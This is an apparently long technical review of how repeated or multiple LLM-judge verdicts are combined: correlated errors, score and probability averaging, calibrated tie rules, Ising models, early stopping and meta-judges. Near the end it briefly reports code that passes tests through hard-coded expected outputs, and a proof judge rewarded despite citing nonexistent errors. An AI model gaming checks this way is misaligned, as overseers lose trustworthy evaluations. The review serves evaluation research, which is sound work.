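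| Panel | RewardBench 2, average judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | RewardBench 2, majority | PKU-SafeRLHF, average judge | PKU-SafeRLHF, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5 | 65 | 69.0 |
| 3 Gemini models | 87 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2 | 65 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3 | 71 | 68.0 |
| All 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5 | 67 | 71.3 |

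GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but on RewardBench 2 they shared more of their errors than the five small models did. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models raised the effective number of votes. The larger group gave the most accurate majority verdicts on PKU-SafeRLHF, but on RewardBench 2 the three strong judges did better without the weaker models.

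Shared errors can also distort significance tests. In another part of the study, ten judge setups voted on each pair in samples of 100, deciding whether the preferred answer was better than the rejected one. On one category of RewardBench 2, a test that treated all 1,000 votes in a sample as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

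Judges from different companies can still share errors. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the average correlation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the missing accuracy, counting only methods that were stable across tests.

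Ambiguous items explain part of the correlation, since the majority label is debatable when people disagree. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Small judges show the same pattern on questions with a known answer. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% with a third as many runs.

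### Errors that survive a different design and more reasoning

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. It compared Jev, a decision model that writes no reasoning, with three inexpensive reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges assessed essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels.

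The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The other judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and label.

More reasoning didn't reduce the overlap. At high effort, the three models wrote 41–180% more tokens than at medium effort, but repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, compared with an expected 51.2%. No model's overall accuracy changed by more than 0.5 points from the default effort setting. Using each company's more expensive model lowered the share of repeated errors only slightly, to 94.8%. Panels that took the median verdict never significantly outperformed their most accurate member.

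These percentages come from an extreme sample, limited to Jev's most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors on the seven datasets, the other judges repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected. The overlap was also smaller, though still large, for Decider, a decision model from another company, Perplexity. The reasoning models repeated 86.5% of Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

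Some of the shared errors may come from the labels or the instructions. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Jev and the reasoning models also gave lower average grades than people on six of the seven datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, every judge is missing the same information, and clearer criteria would probably help more than extra votes or another model.

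Buvanesh and colleagues found an early sign that using a different model as the judge can help. They had gpt-oss-20b score Qwen3.5-4B's solutions instead of having Qwen3.5-4B score its own. With this change, the ranking error after 20 rounds fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 on code. The share of problems where the judge selected a correct solution rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on code. A larger Qwen model also improved on the original judge, so much of the gain may come from using a more capable judge rather than one with different blind spots.

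The comparison with Gemma-4-E4B separates the two explanations better, because Gemma's squared bias on code (0.17) was almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's (0.18). In 7.7% of pairs, only Gemma ranked the correct solution higher, and in 6.2% only Qwen did. Qwen misranked about 23% of pairs, so Gemma was right on about a third of Qwen's errors. Both models were wrong on about 15% of pairs, roughly three times as many as independent errors would produce.

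A second judge of similar ability therefore adds some new information. But with one vote each, the two judges tie on every pair where they disagree, so using that information requires a way to tell which judge to trust.

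## Can verdicts be combined better than by counting them?

Verdicts can be combined better than by counting them, but only by using information that a count discards. Repeated runs of one judge are interchangeable, so when the judge chooses between two answers, the verdicts contain no information beyond the number of votes for each, and taking the majority is usually the best way to use it. The table lists rules that use more than the count, and one that gets the same result from fewer runs. None of them needs another model to read the judge's reasoning.

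| Rule | What it uses besides the count | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | How high each score was | Numerical scores |
| Average over token probabilities | How strongly the judge leaned | Access to those probabilities |
| Weight votes by trace length | How long each run reasoned | Nothing further |
| Calibrate the vote pattern | How often similar votes turned out to be ties | A tie option and a few dozen labelled items |
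| Model the dependence between judges | Which judges tend to agree | Several judges and many unlabelled items |
| Stop early | The order in which votes arrive | Runs made in sequence or small batches |

### Averaging scores and probabilities

Suppose a judge scores two answers three times each, giving the first 7, 7 and 9 and the second 7, 7 and 5. The most common score is 7 for both, so a vote over scores ends in a tie. The averages are 7.7 and 6.3, so the first answer wins. This is how the pointwise judges described earlier gained so much from averaging.

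When scores come from several judges, more consistent judges can be given more weight. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, 2026) studies inverse-variance weighting, in which a judge whose scores have a variance of 1 gets four times the weight of one with a variance of 4. The method assumes that every judge's scores are right on average. It would have given heavy weight to gpt-oss-20b's repeated full marks for a wrong solution, because those scores had almost no variance.

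A judge's token probabilities can supply an average from a single run. When the judge is about to write its score, the software can read the probability p(s) of every possible score s and calculate

mean score = Σₛ s · p(s)

This gives the same result as sampling the final token an unlimited number of times after the same text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this mean with the usual practice of taking the most likely score. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons on RewardBench and MT-Bench. For pointwise judges that scored answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

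Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. The most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the mean score was higher for the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. This accounts for 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 points and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. Even on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs.

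Probabilities also help when a pairwise judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. Suppose it prefers A with probability 0.9 in one order and B with probability 0.6 in the other. Counting the two verdicts gives a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 for A. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, combining the two orders before choosing a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

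They also tried a cautious rule that uses the spread of the distribution. It subtracts from each mean the typical size of the shortfall below it:

cautious score = mean − √(average of max(mean − score, 0)²)

An answer that always scores 7 has a cautious score of 7. An answer that scores 9 or 5 with equal probability also has a mean of 7, but its cautious score is 5.6. Using the cautious score beat using the plain mean by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama, so most of the benefit comes from using the mean.

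Token probabilities are much less useful after a reasoning trace, because the verdict is often close to certain by the time the judge has written its argument. On a scale from 0 to 1, a short explanation cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039. With the mean of the distribution as the score, judges that wrote no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. The explanations in these comparisons were brief, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains that newer reasoning models get from thinking. It does suggest that a reasoning judge's uncertainty appears mostly as variation between traces, so an experimenter has to sample several traces to see it.

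In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) took 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that reasons before answering, and weighted each vote by the average probability of the tokens in its output. Accuracy over eight tasks averaged 58.1% with this weighting, compared with 58.7% for an ordinary majority vote.

### Weighting votes by trace length

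Trace length is another clue to which votes to trust, at least among votes on the same item, where difficulty can't distort the comparison. In *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) give shorter traces more weight. They offer three reasons why long traces are more often wrong: a model may get stuck and repeat itself, each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and GRPO training often divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, which weakens the penalty for long wrong answers.

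Their method converts each length to a standardized value l, the number of standard deviations above or below the average trace for the first question. Each vote then has the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₁·l − w₀))

The starting values are w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1. Suppose two runs choose A with traces one standard deviation shorter than average, and three choose B with traces one standard deviation longer. Each A vote weighs 0.73 and each B vote 0.27, so A wins 1.46 to 0.81 despite having fewer votes.

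The method then adjusts the two parameters without using labels. On each question, it treats the majority answer as correct, fits the curve to that answer with 50 steps of gradient descent, and recalculates the weights before choosing an answer. It carries the parameters over to the next question. In the example, this adjustment would treat the three long traces as correct and weaken the preference for short ones. The method therefore relies on the majority being right often enough for its mistakes to average out.

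Weighting the verdicts adds almost no computing time. In one test, generating four solutions to a competition problem took an average of an hour on one graphics processor, and weighting them took 0.6 milliseconds. Length weighting beat ordinary voting and the other weighting methods tested across eight datasets and 11 models, but all of these models were solving problems rather than judging answers. For a judge, shorter traces might be less reliable, since a short trace may mean that the judge skipped a check. On Tim's cable bill, the run that doesn't recalculate the bundle price is probably the shorter one. A developer could test whether length weighting helps a judge by using stored, labelled verdicts, without running the judge again.

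### Calibrating the pattern of votes

A majority vote treats 5 votes to 4 the same as 9 to 0, but the difference matters when the right verdict may be a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues used labelled examples to fit a rule for turning such splits into verdicts.

Allowing ties can reduce position bias. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 336 pairs of translations that people had rated equal, seeing each pair in both orders. When it had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With a tie option, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times. But the share of ties depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 12.4% to 37.6% across three versions of the same instructions. A raw count of tied votes therefore means little until it is compared with known answers.

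Suppose that a of n votes favour A, b favour B and c are ties. The rule first calculates two quantities, one for the margin and one for the frequency of ties:

s = ½ · ln[(a + 1) / (b + 1)]

t = ln[(c + 1) / (n + 1)]

It then turns them into probabilities, using three fitted parameters β, η₀ and γ:

u = β·s and η = η₀ + γ·t

p(A) = eᵘ / Z, p(B) = e⁻ᵘ / Z, p(tie) = e^η / Z, where Z = eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + e^η

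This is a version of the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard statistical model of comparisons that can end in ties. The final verdict is the one with the lowest expected error, where confusing a tie with a preference counts as an error of 1 and choosing the worse answer counts as an error of 2. The rule therefore returns A if p(A) is above 0.5, B if p(B) is above 0.5, and otherwise a tie.

With 5 votes for A, 4 for B and 3 ties, a majority vote returns A, but the calibrated rule can return a tie. For these votes, s is 0.09 and t is −1.18. With invented parameters β = 2, η₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the rule gives probabilities of 0.34 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.43 for a tie. With the same parameters, 9 votes for A, none for B and 3 ties would give A a probability of 0.86. On a task where true ties are rare, fitting might give η₀ = −1 instead. The 5–4–3 vote would then give A a probability of 0.54,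 and both rules would return A.

Fitting uses 5% of each dataset as a calibration set, for which the labels are known. Minimizing the error directly is difficult because it changes only when a verdict flips, so small changes to the parameters usually have no effect. The researchers instead minimize the discrete ranked probability score, which changes smoothly. It places the verdicts in the order B, tie, A and compares cumulative probabilities with the label:

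loss = (p(B) − H₁)² + (p(B) + p(tie) − H₂)²

H₁ is 1 if the label is B, and 0 otherwise. H₂ is 1 if the label is B or a tie, and 0 if it is A. With the first set of parameters, the 5–4–3 vote has a loss of 0.17 if the label is a tie, 0.49 if it is A, and 0.70 if it is B.

The tests covered two translation datasets, labelled by the majority of six human ratings, and six parts of RewardBench 2. For RewardBench 2, the researchers paired acceptable and unacceptable answers, and labelled a pair a tie if both answers were acceptable or neither was. They sampled votes at a temperature of 0.5 and reversed the order of the answers for half of them. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 random choices of the calibration set.

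| Task | True ties | Majority of 4 | Calibrated, 4 | Gain | Majority of 12 | Calibrated, 12 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 23.7 | 44.2 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 4.9 |
| Chinese–English | 18.3 | 51.5 | 58.3 | 6.8 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 6.8 |
| Factuality | 53.3 | 45.0 | 53.6 | 8.6 | 42.4 | 56.6 | 14.2 |
| Focus | 49.5 | 62.9 | 68.5 | 5.6 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 9.9 |
| Mathematics | 49.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 72.3 | 8.8 |
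| Precise instructions | 50.0 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 1.6 | 53.0 | 60.5 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 49.8 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 63.0 | 72.3 | 9.3 |
| Ties | 71.6 | 84.4 | 90.5 | 6.1 | 84.2 | 91.8 | 7.6 |

Calibrating the votes improved accuracy over majority voting by an average of 5.6 points with four votes and 8.6 with 12. Four calibrated votes beat 12 votes combined by majority on every task, so a few dozen labels improved accuracy more than tripling the compute did. The results were similar for gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model, and on most tasks accuracy levelled off at about 12 votes.

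Much of the gain comes from learning how common ties are. On Factuality, a judge that always answered "tie" would score 53.3%, well above the majority vote and almost level with four calibrated votes. The majority vote returned a tie on only about 6% of those pairs. On Chinese–English translation, the majority vote returned too many ties, about 49% when only 18.3% of pairs were ties. This may be partly because the translation prompt made a tie the default verdict.

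If β is positive, the formula also prevents calibration from reversing a majority, because p(A) can exceed 0.5 only when A has more votes than B. The rule can still turn a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference. On a test where one answer is always better and ties aren't allowed, such as JudgeBench, it would return the same verdicts as a majority vote.

The calibration set can be small. On two representative tasks, 20 labelled items were enough to beat majority voting clearly, and the benefit levelled off after 60 to 80. But the labels have to come from a similar task, since parameters fitted on translation usually transferred poorly to RewardBench 2, and vice versa.

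### When agreement itself is evidence

Counting votes from different judges discards information about which judges agree with each other. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that ignoring this information can cause errors that remain no matter how many judges are added.

Suppose many judges check comments for toxicity. On 90% of toxic comments, 95% of the judges vote "toxic". The other 10% contain disguised insults, and 95% of the judges vote "harmless". On harmless comments, 40% vote "toxic". Each judge is right more often than not on both toxic and harmless comments, yet the majority is wrong about every disguised insult, however many judges vote. A rule based on these patterns would label the disguised insults toxic, because only toxic comments get near-unanimous "harmless" votes.

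The researchers prove that such a gap can persist as the number of judges grows without limit. In their most extreme case, every judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the true label, so a rule that assumes independence can do no better than guess the more common label. However, the judges mostly vote the same way on items with one label and split evenly on items with the other, so the error of the best rule falls towards zero.

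An Ising model, originally a physical model of interacting magnets, can describe these patterns. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". The log-odds that the true label is "yes" are then

log-odds = b₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ·Jⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ bⱼₖ·Jⱼ·Jₖ

The aⱼ terms make up an ordinary weighted vote. The bⱼₖ terms adjust the result when judges j and k both vote "yes", and they are zero if the judges' dependence is the same for both labels.

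Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the effect with three judges, two of which tend to agree when the label is "no" and disagree when it is "yes". As an invented example, suppose those two agree on 90% of "no" items and 30% of "yes" items, and each votes "yes" half the time on both kinds of item. They are then three times as likely to both vote "yes" on a "no" item as on a "yes" item. If they both vote "yes" and the third judge, which is 60% accurate, votes "no", the majority verdict is "yes", but the probability of "no" is 82%, assuming that both labels are equally common.

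The method needs no labelled items. It estimates each item's label from the votes, fits the model to those estimates, uses the model to improve them, and repeats. It needs many items because ten judges form 45 pairs, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000. The judges came from the Claude, gpt-oss, Llama and DeepSeek families, and each voted once on each item at temperature 0. The tasks were to decide whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. Accuracies are percentages.

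| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same dependence for both labels | Ising, separate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

On relevance, the fuller model cut the weighted vote's error rate from 18.0% to 8.8%. These gains are much larger than the ones Kohli obtained by reweighting a panel, so they may depend on the task and the judges. The model was also compared only with other ways of combining ten votes, so the results don't show whether the best single judge would do better, as it usually did against the majority in Kohli's panel.

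A developer with labelled items could instead learn a table of the best verdict for each possible pattern of votes. But seven judges voting yes or no can produce 128 patterns, many of which would rarely appear in a small sample. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) compared such tables with simpler weighted methods on four benchmarks, using different numbers of labels. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

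### Stopping when the leader is safe

Adaptive stopping ends sampling once further votes are unlikely to change the result. The strictest version stops only when a change is impossible. In a vote of nine between two answers, suppose the verdicts arrive as A, A, B, A, A, A. After the sixth, A has five votes and B can reach at most four, so the last three runs are unnecessary. If each run has a 90% chance of returning A, this rule uses 5.6 runs on average and saves 38%. If both answers are equally likely on each run, it saves 16%. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) applied the same principle to models solving problems with a budget of 16 runs, and saved 28–30% of the runs without changing any final answers.

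A looser rule accepts a small risk. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes one developed by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2023. It starts by treating every value of the leader's true vote share as equally likely, then updates that belief with the leader's v₁ votes and the runner-up's v₂. The probability that the leader would win an unlimited vote is

P(leader wins) = P(X ≤ v₁), where X is the number of heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 fair coin tosses

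At 3–0 this is 15/16, or 93.8%, and at 4–0 it is 31/32, or 96.9%. With a 95% threshold, sampling stops after four unanimous verdicts, or at 6–1 if one verdict disagrees. *BARS* (2026) lists several alternatives, such as stopping when a fixed number of consecutive verdicts agree.

Looser rules can save much more than the strict one. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) used a related rule with the open model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500. An average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. The possible savings are smaller for judges, since their accuracy usually levels off after three to five votes. Requesting verdicts one at a time is also slower than running them in parallel.

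A 95% threshold refers to confidence in the judge's own long-run majority verdict, which may be wrong. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stopping rule that targets accuracy instead, but it assumes that each model's accuracy is known and that every new response is independent evidence. If a judge is 80% accurate on both labels, each verdict multiplies the odds in favor of its label by 4, and a lead of three votes reduces the estimated error to 1.5%. Repeated verdicts from one judge violate the independence assumption. On an item that the judge gets wrong 90% of the time, the wrong verdict will probably take a three-vote lead within a few votes.

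The measured reductions in judge runs come from slightly different problems. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano to score 1,000 answers on four qualities. Its method gives each new run to the answer whose estimated score variance, divided by its number of scores so far, is largest. With 50,000 runs, the largest error in any answer's average score was about the same as with 100,000 runs spread evenly across the answers. It was lower in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality and slightly higher in the other four.

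That halves the number of runs per answer, but only from 100 to 50, which is still far more than most developers would pay for. The method also uses its first 20 runs per answer to estimate the variances, so it can't help a developer who can afford only five runs per answer. And it brings the score closer to the judge's own average, which may differ from the score a person would give.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, decide in advance how many judges to use, adding a judge only if it improves predictions on a labelled sample by more than a set amount. On a dataset of chatbot comparisons, their method stopped after one judge and scored 62.6%, while the full panel of seven scored 61.9%. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, it averaged 3.5 judges per item and scored 73.3%, compared with 66.9% for the full panel. However, it chose some of those judges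 using information that a developer would rarely have about new items, namely which part of LLMBar an item came from, including whether it was designed to mislead judges.

### Errors that no rule can remove

Any rule that uses only the verdicts must treat two items with the same votes the same way. For example, when all nine of Kohli's judges agree, such a rule can accept or overturn their verdict, but it can't pick out the unanimous verdicts that are wrong. Scores, probabilities and trace lengths don't help either when they are similar for right and wrong verdicts. The difference may appear only in the reasoning traces, which a second model could read.

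## Can a meta-judge improve on a vote?

A meta-judge is a model that reads sampled verdicts and the reasoning behind them, then filters them, selects one or writes a new one. The best-documented example, a filter that the AI company DeepSeek trained for its own judge, scored 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points higher than a plain vote over the same number of samples. A general-purpose model prompted to combine the verdicts does about as well as a vote. Meta-judges seem more useful for checking objections, because one run may find a real error that the others miss.

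### When a correct minority can win

If ten runs of a judge produce three right verdicts and seven wrong ones, a majority vote returns the wrong verdict. What must happen for a meta-judge to return the right one depends on its design.

| Design | What the meta-judge does | What a rescue requires |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Rates every sample, discards the worst five and leaves the rest to a vote | Keeping all three right verdicts |
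| Selecting | Picks one sample and adopts its verdict | Rating one right verdict above all seven wrong ones |
| Synthesising | Reads all ten samples and writes a new verdict | Preferring the minority's argument, or working out the answer afresh |

If only two of the ten verdicts are right, a filter that keeps five samples can't help, because the right verdict gets at most two of the five votes. Selection can still work if only one verdict is right. If all ten are wrong, only synthesis can produce the right verdict, and when there are just two options, the meta-judge has to reject a verdict that all ten samples agree on.

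A short calculation shows how good a filter has to be. Let a be the probability that it keeps a right verdict and b the probability that it keeps a wrong one. On an item where the judge's item-level accuracy is q, the share of right verdicts among those kept is on average

share = q·a / [q·a + (1 − q)·b]

With enough samples, the right verdict wins if this share is above 0.5, which happens when q is above b/(a + b). A filter that keeps 80% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones lowers the threshold for q from 0.5 to 0.27. For the invented judge whose votes levelled off at 70%, this would raise the limit to 80%, because the vote would now get the items with a q of 0.4 right. It would still get the items with a q of 0.1 wrong, because they require a to be more than nine times b.

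Real judges get many items wrong in most of their runs. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was right in about one run in nine on the coding requirements it usually got wrong. For a filter to leave mostly right verdicts on a requirement with that accuracy, it would have to keep right verdicts at more than 8.5 times the rate at which it keeps wrong ones.

The formula also applies when the meta-judge shares the judge's errors. Suppose that on some kind of question it favors the wrong argument, keeping 50% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones. The threshold rises to 0.58, so if 55% of the verdicts were right, the filter would turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

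### DeepSeek's trained filter

Liu and colleagues built their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. For each question, the judge first writes its own principles, or criteria suited to that question. It then critiques the answers based on those principles and gives each one a score from 1 to 10.

A preliminary experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, the untrained Gemma model's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it wrote its own principles, but GPT-4o's fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles four times for each item and kept only those that had led to the right scores. With these, Gemma reached 68.0% and GPT-4o 77.8%. This procedure needs the correct answers, so it can't be used on new items, but it shows that some samples contain better criteria than others.

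The researchers first fine-tuned the model on sampled principles and critiques, leaving out samples that reached the wrong verdict and questions that every sample got right. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 if the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles raised the accuracy of the judge's single greedy verdict from 67.5% to 69.9%.

To combine samples, the researchers shuffle the answers before each run and add up the scores. Because the judge writes new principles every time, the total also averages over different criteria. But some samples have poor principles or a faulty critique, and a plain sum counts them as much as the others.

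The filter, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model, is a scalar model also built on Gemma-2-27B. It rates each set of principles and critique with a single number. Its training data include samples from the judge it will later filter, each labelled y = 1 if the judge reached the right verdict and y = 0 if it did not. If p is the filter's estimated probability that the verdict is right, training minimizes

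loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the verdict was right and 2.30 if it was wrong, so the filter learns to avoid confident mistakes. At judging time, the filter rates all k samples, and the researchers add up the scores from the half it rated higher. The table gives average accuracy in percent over RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, another benchmark for reward models.

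| Samples | Plain vote | Vote among the top half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight filtered samples beat 32 unfiltered ones. On RewardBench, they also beat a single greedy verdict from a judge with 671 billion parameters.

The plain vote over 32 samples is 3.1 points better than one sampled verdict but only 1.1 points better than the greedy verdict, which scored 69.9%. With the filter, these gains rise to 4.9 and 2.9 points, so the filter adds 1.8 points to the plain vote.

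Voting among several top-rated samples works better than selecting one. Out of 32 samples, keeping only the top-rated one gave 71.5% accuracy, keeping eight gave 72.7%, and keeping 16 gave 72.8%. This is probably because the filter's ratings are noisy, so the top-rated sample is sometimes wrong, and a vote among several good samples can correct the error.

It is less clear whether the filter detects good reasoning or just rates the answers themselves. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model of the same size, which rates answers without writing a critique. It scored higher than the filtered vote on the Correctness half of PPE (66.7% against 63.2%) and on human preference (68.3% against 67.2%), but much lower on RewardBench and RMB. On some tasks, therefore, a scalar model has information that the judge lacks, and adding its ratings directly to the plain vote might produce part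 of the same gain. Testing that combination would separate the two explanations.

### Prompting a model to combine verdicts

Most developers don't have a trained filter and would instead prompt a model to read the samples. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested two versions of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both judge and meta-judge. In one, the model selects the most consistent of the sampled verdicts, and in the other, it writes a new verdict after reading them all. The table shows percent accuracy with 12 samples.

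| Task | Majority vote | Selecting | Synthesising |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 46.7 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Chinese–English | 53.9 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| Factuality | 42.4 | 47.5 | 46.1 |
| Focus | 62.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 63.5 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| Precise instructions | 53.0 | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| Safety | 63.0 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Ties | 84.2 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Average | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |

Both methods beat the vote on Chinese–English translation and Factuality and lost on the other six tasks. On those two tasks, the vote produced far too many or far too few ties, so the meta-judge may have helped by changing the number of ties rather than by finding better arguments. The selecting prompt also isn't designed to pick a minority verdict, since the most consistent verdict will usually be the most common one. The calibrated vote from the same study, which doesn't use the reasoning, beat both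 methods on every task.

A meta-judge that synthesised ten verdicts did slightly better than a majority vote on JudgeBench. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both judge and meta-judge. The judge scored 64.6% with a plain prompt that asked only for a letter, and 74.0% with a prompt that told it to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in the explanation and then decide. A majority vote over ten verdicts from the second prompt scored 77.7%. When the model instead read all ten, listed their strengths and weaknesses and wrote a final verdict, it scored 78.6%.

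The meta-judge thus added 0.9 points, or three items out of 350, which could easily be chance. Morandi also reports that the meta-judge disagreed with the vote on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. That would be a net gain of 12 items, or 3.4 points, so the two results conflict. The critic's unreadable verdicts counted as errors, but they made up only 1.4% of items, too few to explain the difference. In a smaller test on 100 items with three random seeds, the meta-judge averaged 78.0% and the vote 77.4%.

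Having several samples to compare seemed to help. When Morandi asked the model to explain, criticise itself and decide within one run, it scored 70.4%, compared with 74.0% without the self-criticism. A model that has already produced a wrong answer may generate arguments for it instead of correcting it.

Morandi also inspected the 75 pairs that the meta-judge still got wrong. In about a quarter, one program passed the visible tests only because the expected outputs were hard-coded, and all ten samples missed this. Others involved a fact the model lacked or a wrong step in a mathematical solution that most samples repeated. In the remaining quarter, the worse answer was longer or more polished, and the meta-judge favored such answers, as the judge did. A different model might not favor them, and a tool that runs code could catch the hard-coded outputs.

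Synthesis may help more when the inputs contain different evidence. *SMART* (2026) collects separate premises for and against a factual claim before reaching a verdict. A model that reasoned over all the premises gave more consistent results than a majority vote over them, with reported improvements of 8% and 5% on two test sets. Repeated runs of one judge usually provide less varied evidence, because they draw on the same text and knowledge.

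### Checking objections to a proof

Majority voting is poorly suited to finding subtle errors in proofs. If only two of nine runs notice an error, they are outvoted, even though the other seven found no evidence against it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that voting was almost useless for this task. Its alternative method, which rejects a proof if any run reports an error, kept improving with more runs.

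A judge may report errors that don't exist, so accepting every objection is risky. A meta-judge can reduce this problem by checking the objections, which is called meta-verification. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each run has a 20% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of raising a false objection to a sound one. The meta-judge confirms 90% of real objections and 10% of false ones, and all of these events are independent.

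| Rule for nine runs | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2% | 0.1% |
| Any objection | 87% | 61% |
| Any confirmed objection | 83% | 9% |

The meta-judge removes most of the judge's false objections and keeps nearly all of the correct ones. It would help less if it tended to accept the same false objections that the judge makes. In *CAPE* (2025), meta-verification reduced the rate at which judges reported nonexistent problems from 19% to 4%.

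Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used meta-verification to train a judge of mathematical proofs. The judge lists any problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, training rewarded it for producing the right format and a score close to the expert's:

reward = format reward × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|)

Under this reward, a judge that gives a flawed proof the right low score earns full reward even if the errors it cites don't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade a sample of the judge's analyses and trained a meta-judge to reproduce those grades. They multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-judge's grade, so an analysis that cited nonexistent errors earned less.

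After this change, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate. The quality scores came from the same meta-judge that supplied the training reward, so the increase may partly reflect that model's biases.

Shao and colleagues later used repeated verdicts and meta-verification together to label new proofs:

1. The judge analyses each proof n times.
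2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-judge makes m assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score found, the proof receives that score.
4. If the meta-judge confirms no problem in any analysis, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

Under this procedure, a few confirmed objections can outweigh a large majority of favourable verdicts. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgement. It can also decline to label an uncertain proof, which a judge usually can't do when a developer needs a verdict on every item.

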